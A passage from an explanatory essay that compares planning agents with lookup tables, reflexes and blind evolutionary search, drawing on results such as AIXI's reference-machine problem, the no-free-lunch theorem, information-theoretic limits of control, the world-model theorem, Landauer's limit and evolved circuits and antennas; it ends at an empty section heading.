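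Acting is different, because an agent may never try the action that would prove it wrong. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example. It takes an arbitrary policy and constructs a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment where any departure from the policy means zero reward forever. An AIXI based on this machine follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see in an ordinary environment, so it never gets evidence that the punishment isn't real.

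This can make AIXI do worse than chance. For example, if the task is to predict a string of bits and the policy gets one bit in three right, AIXI sticks to the policy, even though tossing a coin would get about half the bits right.

An agent's score on the intelligence measure also depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. They also proved that for any given AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1.

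Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translation between the machine and an ordinary one doesn't help much. If AIXI must obey the policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, ten extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the hellish one. The comparison would also depend on which machine counts as ordinary.

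Adding some exploration to AIXI helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration has its own dangers. Some of the guarantees for exploring agents are only that they will eventually do as well as their situation allows, which is easily met by an agent that has fallen into a pit it can't climb out of.

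Whether to favour simple environments at all is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without some weighting of environments there is no single maximum, and each candidate weighting needs a defence. AIXI therefore proves that a planner is the best possible agent only relative to a chosen weighting, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

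### An agent outside its world

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) compares the usual picture of AI, with software as the mind and hardware as the body, to Descartes's theory that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland. What software does depends on the machine that interprets it, so he argues that no claim about the performance of software alone can be objective. He sees the result about reference machines as a symptom of this problem.

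Bennett's alternative makes the agent part of its environment and describes it by its inputs and outputs. Many rules usually fit a set of examples, and Bennett prefers the "weakest", meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities while still giving only correct outputs. He proves that, if every task is equally likely, the weakest rule has the best chance of working on a wider task. His upper bound on intelligence is the weakest correct rule in whatever vocabulary allows the weakest rules. Real systems can't reach it because their vocabularies are finite. He concludes that general AI will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed.

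That conclusion seems stronger than the proof supports. Bennett avoids choosing a reference machine, but he has to weight all tasks equally, which is also a choice. He argues that any other weighting would mean the environment preferred some goals to others, but some tasks can come up more often without the environment preferring anything. His bound also concerns how well a system learns from few examples, not how much it can achieve, and he says himself that making a human more intelligent is unlikely to improve their driving.

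His point about separating agent from environment matters more for comparing planners with non-planners. In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the environment receives only the agent's actions, so the agent loses nothing by thinking. In the physical world, a brain uses food, a computer gives off heat, and a predator may attack while its prey is still deliberating. How an agent chooses its actions can therefore affect its results, even if the actions are the same.

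### A table that copies a planner

If only actions count, non-planners can do at least as well as planners. A table could list what the best planner would do in every possible situation. A machine that looks up its situation and does what the table says would behave exactly as the planner would, without planning anything.

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that such a table could pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The idea is now usually associated with Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block argued against the view that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. He first put that view in the strongest form he could, defining conversational intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". He then described a machine that meets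 this standard by looking up its replies. He concluded that the machine isn't intelligent, and therefore that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

Not everyone accepts this. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process inside it, shows that it lacks intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, provided it performs well. The comparison of ceilings needs only Block's claim that a table could perform as well as a thinker, which they grant.

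Leike and Hutter make the argument precise. A table can copy any agent's first k steps and act arbitrarily afterwards. If later rewards count for less, it loses at most the share of the total weight that falls after step k. When each step counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, this share is 0.95ᵏ, or about 0.006 for 100 steps, on a scale where the best possible result is 1. A 100-step table can therefore come within about 0.006 of any planner's score, including AIXI's, in every environment.

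The proof shows that the table exists, but not how to fill it in. No program can reliably compute AIXI's choices.

### A planner that runs a blind search

The opposite argument is that a planner can run any blind procedure and use the result. It can try every setting of a lock, for example, and if natural selection turns out to be the best way to design a wing, it can breed birds or simulate their evolution. So planners can do at least as well as non-planners, apart from the extra time and resources needed to choose the procedure and run it indirectly.

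This extra time can be enormous or trivial. An essay from the Foresight Institute points out that a person with a pencil and enough paper could work through any AI program by hand, and in that sense human intelligence is already equivalent to any other. It estimates that the person would be about a quadrillion times slower than the computer, so one second of the program's work would take about 32 million years. A planner who owns a computer can avoid nearly all of this delay by running the program on it.

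In one argument, the table gets its good moves from a planner, and in the other, the planner gets its good designs from a blind search. Under the earlier rule, a process gets credit only for what it adds, so the table gets very little. A planner that hands everything over to evolution also gets very little, unless choosing the procedure was the difficult part.

The arguments imply that the two ceilings nearly coincide in principle, because the score depends only on behaviour, and with unlimited resources both kinds of system can produce any behaviour. This holds for every reference machine, including the hellish ones, because changing the weights changes which behaviour is best, but both kinds of system can still produce it. The conclusion fails if rewards or punishments depend on the method itself. For example, planners have a lower ceiling in a town where the police arrest anyone with a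 plan.

### What the table costs

A table covering only 100 steps is already too large to build. Suppose the agent receives one byte at each step, which is about enough for one letter of English text, so 100 steps carry about one sentence. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10²⁴¹, and the table needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store more than 10¹⁶⁰ entries.

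A program that works out its answers doesn't grow in this way. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a LessWrong post, uses this difference to test what is inside a sealed box. If the box answers more questions correctly than a table of its size could hold, it must be doing more than looking up answers. The post's example is a function that adds a thousand zeros to the end of its input. By the post's formula, a table covering a million inputs, each with a different output, needs at least 42 million bits, even with the best possible compression. A program that adds the zeros stays the same length however many inputs there are, and also works on inputs nobody has tried.

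In the comments, one reader objected that the line between tables and calculations is blurred, since most real programs use both. For example, a program might divide a number by ten, then look up the square of the remainder. The post's author agreed that such hybrids exist but thought that this one had captured something about the function that a plain table would not.

Something also has to produce the table. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky discusses a philosopher's story about a skull that contains a giant lookup table of everything some human brain would do. He asks how such a wildly improbable table got there. If someone made it by recording a planner, the planner worked out its entries. Otherwise the table needs another explanation, and chance is not a plausible one.

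The two containment arguments therefore require very different amounts of resources. Every extra byte of history makes the table 256 times larger, whereas a planner that starts a blind search needs only enough resources to run the search and to decide to start it. This gives planners an advantage over tables, but not necessarily over other stored policies. A stored policy can be much more compact than a table of histories if many histories call for the same action, as with the habit of always climbing the slide, which takes one line.

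### Chess endings

Chess players already use tables that allow perfect play. Endgame tablebases give the result, with best play on both sides, of every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, except the rare positions where castling is still possible. Programmers build them backwards from checkmate, first finding the positions from which one move leads to checkmate, and continuing until no new results appear. A program that uses the tables tries each legal move and looks up the resulting position. The tables could easily store the best move instead, and then the program wouldn't have to look ahead at all.

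Chess endgame tablebases can win positions that take hundreds of accurate moves, far beyond what a grandmaster can calculate. No planner, however intelligent, can improve on them, because the best possible result from a won position is a win. Yampolskiy (2017) argues in *The Singularity May Be Near* that the same is true of checkers, which researchers solved in 2007, because a player who has an optimal strategy cannot improve further.

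Tablebases also answer Yudkowsky's question. Their results came from exhaustive search rather than from copying a strong player, although people who planned wrote the search programs. Tablebases are possible because the current position contains nearly all the information needed to choose the best move. Millions of different games can reach the same ending and share one entry, so the tables don't need a separate entry for each sequence of moves. Even so, extending them to all 32 pieces is far out of reach. Neural networks that choose moves without search need much less storage but make some mistakes.

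Tablebases define "perfect" play by assuming an opponent who never errs, so they treat all drawn positions as equal. A player who can guess what a tired human will overlook may choose the drawn position that is hardest for the human to defend, and win. That player could score more points against humans than the tablebase would. A different table could store those traps as well, but it would need an entry for each kind of opponent.

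### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible optimisation problems (summarised in Pfister and Jud, 2025, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*). If one algorithm does better than another on some problems, it does worse on the rest. This well-known theorem seems to pose another challenge to planners. It gives every problem equal weight and counts only how many different possibilities an algorithm has examined, ignoring computing time.

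A small case shows why it is true. There are three boxes, A, B and C, and each contains either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and keeps the better number.

| Contents of A, B, C | Open A, then B | Open B, then C | Open A, then B if A holds 1, or C if A holds 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
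| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.75** |

The third searcher gains nothing by using what it finds in A to decide where to look next, because each of the other boxes is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 whatever A holds. Any two different boxes both hold 0 in a quarter of the arrangements, so every search that opens two different boxes averages 0.75. A searcher can do worse only by opening the same box twice, which lowers the average to 0.5.

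The theorem depends on counting all eight arrangements equally, which leaves no regularities to learn. It therefore doesn't show that intelligence is useless or that random search is the only general method. Suppose instead that the numbers never fall from A to C. Only four arrangements are left: 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1. Opening C alone now averages 0.75, as much as opening all three, while opening A and then B averages 0.5.

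Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem's condition of equal weights doesn't hold for their measure, because it gives simple environments more weight. They concede that a more general theorem might limit every agent that a computer could run, but they knew of none.

Pfister and Jud point out that the more an algorithm assumes about the world, the better it does if the assumptions are true and the worse it does if they are false. If the numbers never rise from A to C, a searcher that still opens C and then B averages only 0.5, while the one that opens A first gets 0.75. Blind optimisers run the same risk. Natural selection works by small changes, so it relies on similar bodies having similar chances of survival. Without that regularity, it would do no better than picking bodies at random.

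The theorem is also about limited trials. A searcher that may open all three boxes always finds the best number, whatever the order, so the theorem doesn't change the ceiling in principle. Regularities alone don't favour planners either. Someone who knows that the numbers never fall can reason that C is the best box to open, but a machine built to open C first does equally well without reasoning. Pfister and Jud make the general point that when all the conditions are known in advance, ready-made skills can replace intelligence, which is needed only where conditions are new or nobody has supplied the skill.

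## Theorems about what an optimiser must know and spend

Planners and non-planners have nearly the same ceiling when resources are unlimited, but limited resources can make their ceilings differ, because looking ahead takes knowledge, time and energy. Several theorems set a minimum for what a successful optimiser must know about its surroundings, and physics sets a minimum for what it must spend. Hardly any of these results refer to planning, so the comparison depends on which kind of system meets these minimums with fewer resources.

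### What an observation is worth

A controller can act with or without first measuring the system it controls. A thermostat measures the temperature before it switches the heating on, while a handbrake does the same thing whatever the car is doing. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) worked out how much a controller can gain by measuring first.

They measured control by the fall in a system's entropy, which here means uncertainty about its state, in bits. Ten switches set at random have 1,024 equally likely settings, which makes 10 bits of entropy. If someone turns them all off, the entropy is zero. The theorem is

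H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C)

where X is the state at the start, C is the controller's action, X′ is the state afterwards and H stands for entropy. B is the largest fall in entropy that any blind controller could achieve with the same choice of actions, from whatever starting conditions suit it best. I(X;C), the mutual information, is how much an onlooker would learn about the starting state by seeing which action the controller took. For a blind controller it is zero.

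Touchette and Lloyd gave a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004):

1. Group together all the cases in which the controller takes the same action. Within a group, it does just what a blind controller that always took that action would do, so the entropy of the group can't fall by more than B.
2. Average over the groups. Let H(X|C) be the uncertainty about the starting state for an onlooker who knows the action. That onlooker's uncertainty about the final state is at least H(X|C) − B.
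3. An onlooker who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain, so H(X′) is also at least H(X|C) − B.
4. The fall in entropy, H(X) − H(X′), is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + B. The difference H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information, which gives the theorem.

Suppose the controller of the ten switches can flip any of them but can't see them. Flipping a particular set of switches only rearranges the 1,024 settings, which remain equally likely, so a blind controller removes no entropy and B is zero. If the controller can see the first three switches, it can turn off whichever of them are on. Those three are then certainly off and the other seven are still random, so the entropy falls from 10 bits to 7. By the theorem, no use of a 3-bit measurement could remove more. A sensor that misreads one switch in ten supplies only about 0.53 bits per switch, so reading three switches lets the controller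 remove about 1.6 bits.

A blind controller can remove all 10 bits if it also has a lever that turns all ten switches off at once. Similarly, a ball in a bowl settles at the bottom from any starting point, so nobody needs to know where it started. A commenter under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* gave the example of a black hole, which draws distant matter into a small set of states with no model of anything. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a LessWrong exposition of the theorem, compares ear plugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Ear plugs block sound without any information about it. The headphones have to detect the incoming sound to produce the wave that cancels it, which also allows them to let voices through.

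Chaotic systems, in which small errors grow, are at the other extreme. If uncertainty about the system's position doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least one new bit per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing. Control is impossible here without observation, whereas in a bowl observation makes no difference, so the value of information depends heavily on what the surroundings do by themselves.

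### Information that goes to waste

The theorem, sometimes summarised as "one bit of information, one bit of control", limits the total control gained from information, and individual bits needn't be equally useful. In a game from the LessWrong exposition, a computer picks a string of five bits at random and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. The best blind guess lowers its entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees four of the five bits can get it down to 2.83, and one who sees all five can get it to zero. The fifth bit therefore adds 2.83 bits of control, which is consistent with the theorem because the first four together add only 2.11.

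A controller needs information to beat the best blind controller, but information alone is not enough. A player could see all five bits and always enter the opposite string. The guesses would then carry complete information about the computer's string but have no effect on the output.

The theorem is therefore most useful for inferring from a player's results how much information the player has. *Proof Explained*, the sequel to the exposition, gives B as 1 bit for this game. An observer who sees a player remove 2.17 bits can infer that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information, though the player actually has 4 bits.

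The result has two limitations as a theorem about optimisation. It concerns a single action, though *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a similar result for repeated actions in physical systems. It also measures success by how predictable the outcome is, so a mechanic who wrecks every engine would score well. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), later researchers extended the analysis to a broader class of objective functions, which is closer to what most people mean by a goal.

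These results give planners no inherent advantage over trial and error. In the lock with 60 switches that click in the right position, each switch is at first as likely to be wrong as right, and flipping switches without using the clicks doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Opening the lock reliably therefore takes 60 bits of information, which both the locksmith and the mechanism that keeps whatever clicks get from the clicks. Trial and error is a way of observing, so natural selection can also satisfy the theorem, getting its information from deaths. A planner gains an advantage only if it extracts more information from each trial or makes better use of the information it has.

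### From information to a world model

Mutual information with the current state falls far short of a world model, which must contain information about what actions would do. The headphones respond to the current sound and don't need predictions about the rest of the day. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* treats mutual information as probably necessary for a world model, but not sufficient.

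In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy must always respond to the same state in the same way. The theorem is often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it shows something weaker. A machine that takes the same action in every state meets the theorem's condition without modelling anything.

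Researchers use "model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) defines the term exactly but very broadly. Under its definition, a regulator contains a model of its world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world. A key would therefore contain a model of its lock, since knowing the key's shape shortens the description of the lock.

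Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a world model more strictly, as a set of estimates, accurate to within a stated error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Such a model is enough to simulate the whole environment. They asked whether a system could succeed at many different tasks without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that it could, because the world is its own best model and a machine can keep checking it.

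### How a choice reveals a probability

Their proof treats the agent as a black box and uses only its choices between goals. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. An experimenter gives it the compound goal of pushing the door 100 times, closing it after each success, and getting it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these two results. It can't influence how the door behaves, so it can do well only by committing to the more likely result.

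The robot should commit to "more than 10" if r is 10, and to "at most 60" if r is 60. A robot that chooses perfectly switches to "at most r" when r reaches about 30, so an experimenter who has seen only its first moves can tell that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the full set of probabilities. The robot's choices therefore contain a world model, however the robot works internally.

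Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate, δ. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If it can do this for goals with up to n stages, then the estimate p̂ of a probability p satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the sticky door fails 10 per cent of the time, an agent competent at goals of 101 stages must have a model that gives this probability to within about 0.07. For goals of 10,001 stages, the model must be accurate to within about 0.007. Longer goals require a more accurate model because small errors are more likely to matter. A competent agent can still miss rare events. With goals of 101 stages, the error allowed for a one-in-a-thousand accident is more than four times the true probability, so the agent might treat the accident as impossible.

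Agents that care only about the next step don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can choose perfectly among immediate goals even though its choices give no useful bounds on the underlying probabilities. To open the door on the next try, the agent only needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, not whether pushing works 30 or 90 per cent of the time.

They also tested the method on trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

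### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires an environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent must see the whole state, never act at random, and be able to get from any state to any other. The proof needs the last condition because the robot must be able to return to the door for another push, but this rules out death, breakages and anything else that can't be undone.

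Some of these assumptions are unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. The extension to randomising agents matters because random methods sometimes succeed with less understanding than fixed ones. For example, a quick test for prime numbers uses random trials and fairly simple facts about arithmetic, while the known fast test without randomness relies on deeper algebra. Cifuentes shows that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising, although its choices then reveal the probabilities less precisely. The proof also requires far fewer goals.

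The most important condition for this comparison is generality, which natural selection, thermostats and chess tablebases don't meet. For example, we can't give natural selection a new goal with 100 stages and expect it to succeed on the first attempt nearly as often as possible. An optimiser that has only one goal, or that can tolerate many failures, may therefore do extremely well without a world model in the theorem's sense.

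### Why a world model is not an intention

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a model of how the world works, so there is no "model-free" route to one. They say they have shown only that the agent has this model, not that it uses the model to plan.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to represent outcomes or predict the effects of its actions. An enormous table of the best response to every goal in every situation would pass the experimenter's test, and its entries would contain the model, but the table wouldn't predict anything. Nor does prediction require intentions, since a weather simulation predicts a great deal and has none. The agents in the theorem also receive their goals from outside, so the proof doesn't show where a system's goals might come from, or whether it would have any if nobody supplied them.

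The theorem does support planners indirectly, through storage requirements. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a stored policy for one simple goal records one of the five actions for each state, which takes about 46 bits. A full world model has up to 1,900 independent probabilities. At 10 bits each, they take 19,000 bits, about 400 times as much as the policy. But each new goal needs another policy, while the model stays the same size. Beyond about 400 unrelated goals, the model takes less space than the policies, though a system that stores only the model must work out what to do each time.

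### The best program for a given machine

Thinking takes time, so the best agent isn't necessarily the one that makes the best decisions. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, built this into their definition of an ideal agent. They began with perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected value. No real machine can do this in a complicated world, because it can't choose instantly. A machine might instead eventually reach the decision that would have been right when it started thinking, but a chess program that worked this way could take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

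A machine could decide how much to think before each decision, but that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian therefore judged whole programs instead of individual decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program performs best in its environment among all the programs its machine can run.

This definition doesn't require the best program to plan or reason. Russell and Subramanian wanted to allow for the view of researchers such as Brooks, who believed that a machine could do the right thing without either. For some machines and tasks, the bounded-optimal program may therefore be a reflex. In Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting example, even a good decision is useless if it comes after the letter has gone past.

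Limits on memory can even help. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Perfect reasoners who play a known number of rounds betray each other in every one. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem that players with limited memory can settle into almost complete cooperation, which leaves them better off than the perfect reasoners.

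Somebody or something still has to find the best program. Designers can spend years planning a reflex that runs in a millisecond, and the planning time per use may be tiny if the reflex runs a billion times. Bounded optimality sets the ceiling for a given machine but does not establish whether a designer, a training run or natural selection could reach it.

### A planner and a reflex on the same battery

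A hypothetical example shows how the comparison can go either way. A planner succeeds at 95 per cent of steps and uses 1 joule per step. A reflex succeeds at 80 per cent and uses 0.1 joules per step. Each has a 100-joule battery.

If every step is a separate task, the planner succeeds in 95 of its 100 attempts and the reflex in 800 of its 1,000. The planner is more reliable, but the reflex completes over eight times as many tasks.

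Suppose that a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and that mistakes show up only at the end. The planner completes a task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and can make five attempts, so it averages about 1.8 successes. The reflex completes one with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, and can make 50 attempts, so it averages about 0.6. With these numbers, the planner averages more successes than the reflex when a task has 14 or more steps.

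The planner does better because an early mistake ruins all the later work, not because the task is long. If each mistake is obvious at once and the failed step can be retried, the reflex completes 20 steps in an average of 25 tries, using 2.5 joules. It then finishes 40 tasks, while the planner finishes fewer than five.

| Task | Planner's expected successes | Reflex's expected successes |
|---|---|---|
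| Single steps | 95 | 800 |
| 20 steps, mistakes show up only at the end | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 steps, the attempt stops at the first mistake | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 20 steps, a failed step can be tried again | 4.8 | 40 |

The clicking lock belongs in the last row, and a lock that stays silent until all the switches are right belongs in the second row. Natural selection works best where partial successes survive, while planning is most useful where they don't.

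The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. This overstates the reflex's chance of success, because a reflex that always responds to the same situation in the same way will also fail in the same way. A second attempt helps only if there is some source of variation. The example also compares only pure reflex with pure planning. A system that acted by reflex and planned only at the steps it couldn't undo might do better than either.

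The scarce resource may be opportunities rather than energy. Suppose that each opportunity comes only once and success yields v joules. The planner's expected net gain per opportunity is then 0.95v − 1 joules and the reflex's is 0.8v − 0.1, so planning is better whenever v is more than 6. Low-energy attempts win even at single steps when opportunities are plentiful and energy is short, but the planner wins when opportunities are few and rewards are large.

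### The energy cost of a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit applies because erasure turns two possible states into one. This lowers the entropy of the memory, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

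The same limit holds for a brain, a computer running a search and a blind controller, which is a machine that acts without looking. Touchette and Lloyd point out that it applies to a blind controller because any entropy the controller removes from a system must reappear in the controller or the surroundings. The ball that settles in the bowl, for instance, warms the bowl slightly through friction.

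Other operations on information don't necessarily require a minimum amount of energy by themselves. Landauer's *Minimal Energy Requirements in Communication* (1996) disputed the common belief that sending a bit must take at least kT ln 2 of energy. According to the American Physical Society, Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda found that neither measuring something nor erasing the record has a minimum energy requirement by itself, but the two together do. Erasing a record can take less energy than Landauer's figure if the memory has a suitable physical design, but measurement then takes more. The minimum for the pair depends only on the mutual information between the record and the thing measured, the same kind of quantity that limits a controller in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem.

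In practice, the energy floor is too low to decide many contests. The 100 joules in the battery would be enough to erase about 3 × 10²² bits, so neither the planner nor the reflex comes close to that limit. Even an exhaustive search of the silent lock's 2⁶⁰ settings, erasing one bit for each, would need a minimum of only about 0.003 joules, and the real obstacle would be time. With 200 switches, the minimum would be about 5 × 10³⁹ joules, roughly what the Sun gives off in 400,000 years. A computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid this minimum. The floor matters much only for search without feedback, since a 200-switch lock that clicks needs just 200 tries.

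### When prediction pays for itself

If handling information takes a minimum amount of energy, it isn't obvious that gathering it can ever yield a net gain. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, can't gain energy overall from a gas that starts at one temperature. The second law of thermodynamics requires that the energy it gets from sorting be at most what it uses to measure molecules and erase its records.

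Animals and engineers do better because their surroundings contain stored energy. Ten bits are enough to pick out one tree from 1,024, and erasing them at Landauer's limit takes about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. An apple on that tree supplies roughly 400,000 joules. A prediction can therefore yield vastly more energy than the minimum it requires, provided that a small, well-aimed action releases a large amount.

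*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) centres on this sort of leverage. Fagan defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system brings about per unit of information it irreversibly processes. He subtracts what the surroundings would have done if the system had remained passive, so that systems don't get credit for events that would have happened anyway. He also generalises Landauer's limit from heat to other conserved quantities, such as electric charge and angular momentum. The framework is very ambitious, and he also uses it to explore quantum measurement and gravity.

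A measure like Fagan's would partly provide the common unit that has been missing from comparisons between engineers and natural selection. Someone would still have to specify which work counts towards the goal, and a system that took a million years could score as well as one that took a second. Another drawback, shared with other definitions of intelligence as efficiency, is that a system can score well without planning. If the energy used by the planner and the reflex reflected how much information each erased, the reflex would count as more intelligent at single steps, and the planner at long tasks with hidden mistakes.

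## Experiments that compare blind search with planning

Under the theorems, either blind search or planning can do better, depending on the resources each trial takes and whether partial successes survive. An experiment could settle particular cases by giving a planner and a blind process the same problem, scoring and resources, but few experiments have done all of this. Some of the most famous give results only for a blind process.

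### A circuit that exploits its chip

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Evolution configured 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire, and each cell performs a simple logical operation. A cell responds within five billionths of a second. Even one cycle of the faster tone lasts 20,000 times as long, and the circuit had no clock to time it.

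A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. Thompson's program began with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip and scored its performance over five seconds. It then bred a new generation, mostly from the higher-scoring strings, by combining pairs and flipping two or three bits at random. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best one made no visible errors. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and tested about 250,000 of roughly 10⁵⁴² possible circuits.

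Only 32 cells affected how well the circuit worked. A few of these had no connection that could carry a signal to the output, yet the circuit did worse when Thompson held their outputs constant. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Engineers can't calculate such effects for every piece of metal and silicon, so they split circuits into parts that interact in a few well-understood ways, which rules out many possible circuits. Evolution didn't need these calculations because it selected circuits by their measured behaviour.

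This is good evidence that blind search can reach designs that human methods exclude. It is less clear whether those designs are better, because Thompson didn't test a human design against the evolved one. He thought it reasonable to claim that an engineer would have needed much more silicon, but accepted that a genius might prove him wrong. The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly only over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, and its score fell by about 7 per cent when Thompson loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, though another 100 generations of evolution corrected this. An engineer's simplifications waste some of what a chip can do, but they allow the design to work on every chip of the same type.

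### An antenna against a human design

In 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission with antennas that an evolutionary program had designed. A contractor had also designed a conventional helical antenna for the mission. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues reported that a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of conventional ones. The evolved design took about three person-months of work and the conventional one about five. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, the team altered the requirements, ran the program again and had a new antenna in about a month.

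The evolved antenna performed better than the contractor's and took less staff time to design. Evolution almost certainly needed more trials, since the program simulated far more antennas than a team of engineers could consider. This hardly mattered because simulating an antenna takes little effort, but it would have mattered a great deal if someone had had to build every candidate. This was also only one comparison with one contractor, and an engineer with more time and the same simulator might have matched the evolved antenna's performance.

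A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Surprising examples of non-human optimization* objected that many chips optimised in a simulator had failed in reality, either because they relied on the simulator's bugs or because they weren't robust. NASA's team avoided this by building and measuring the antennas before launch. Thompson didn't use a simulator, but his circuit depended on the peculiarities of one chip.

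The systems that followed these two results combine evolution with language models. One of them, AlphaEvolve, has simplified part of a circuit design for Google's AI chips.

### Packing records and word cubes

On internet forums, defenders of evolutionary search tend to cite records. One pointed to Packomania, a website that lists the tightest known ways to pack circles into a square. He gave his evolutionary program only two requirements, that the circles must not overlap and that the square should be as small as possible, but it held many of the records in competition with mathematicians and their software.

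In the thread on surprising examples, a commenter described evolving three-dimensional crosswords, cubes of letters seven or eight wide that spell English words in every direction. He estimated that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to combine words in such a cube, of which perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ are consistent. If so, a random attempt would succeed once in 10³⁰⁰ tries, and a finished cube represents about 1,000 bits of optimisation power. His program produced one cube a minute on an ordinary PC. He knew of no intelligent program that could do it, but he didn't report testing his program against software that works out which letters can still fit.

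A critic replied that packing is a special case, where reasoning can help no further and only trial and error is left. He expected machines that could reason to make and test changes intelligently, except in a few fields where an extra trial takes less effort than the reasoning it would save. The defender objected that brute force could never pack 400 spheres into a cube. That is true, but evolution differs from brute force because it keeps partial successes, and a planner can keep them too.

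The critic seems right about why evolution does well at packing. No theory gives the best arrangement of several hundred circles, so a mathematician's understanding saves few trials, and a program that runs trials quickly has the advantage. But he may have conceded more than he intended, because if reasoning stops helping on many hard problems, blind search finds the best results that anyone can reach on them. His prediction about intelligent changes was testable, and since 2025 researchers have built systems that work much as he described.

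### Go and chess without search

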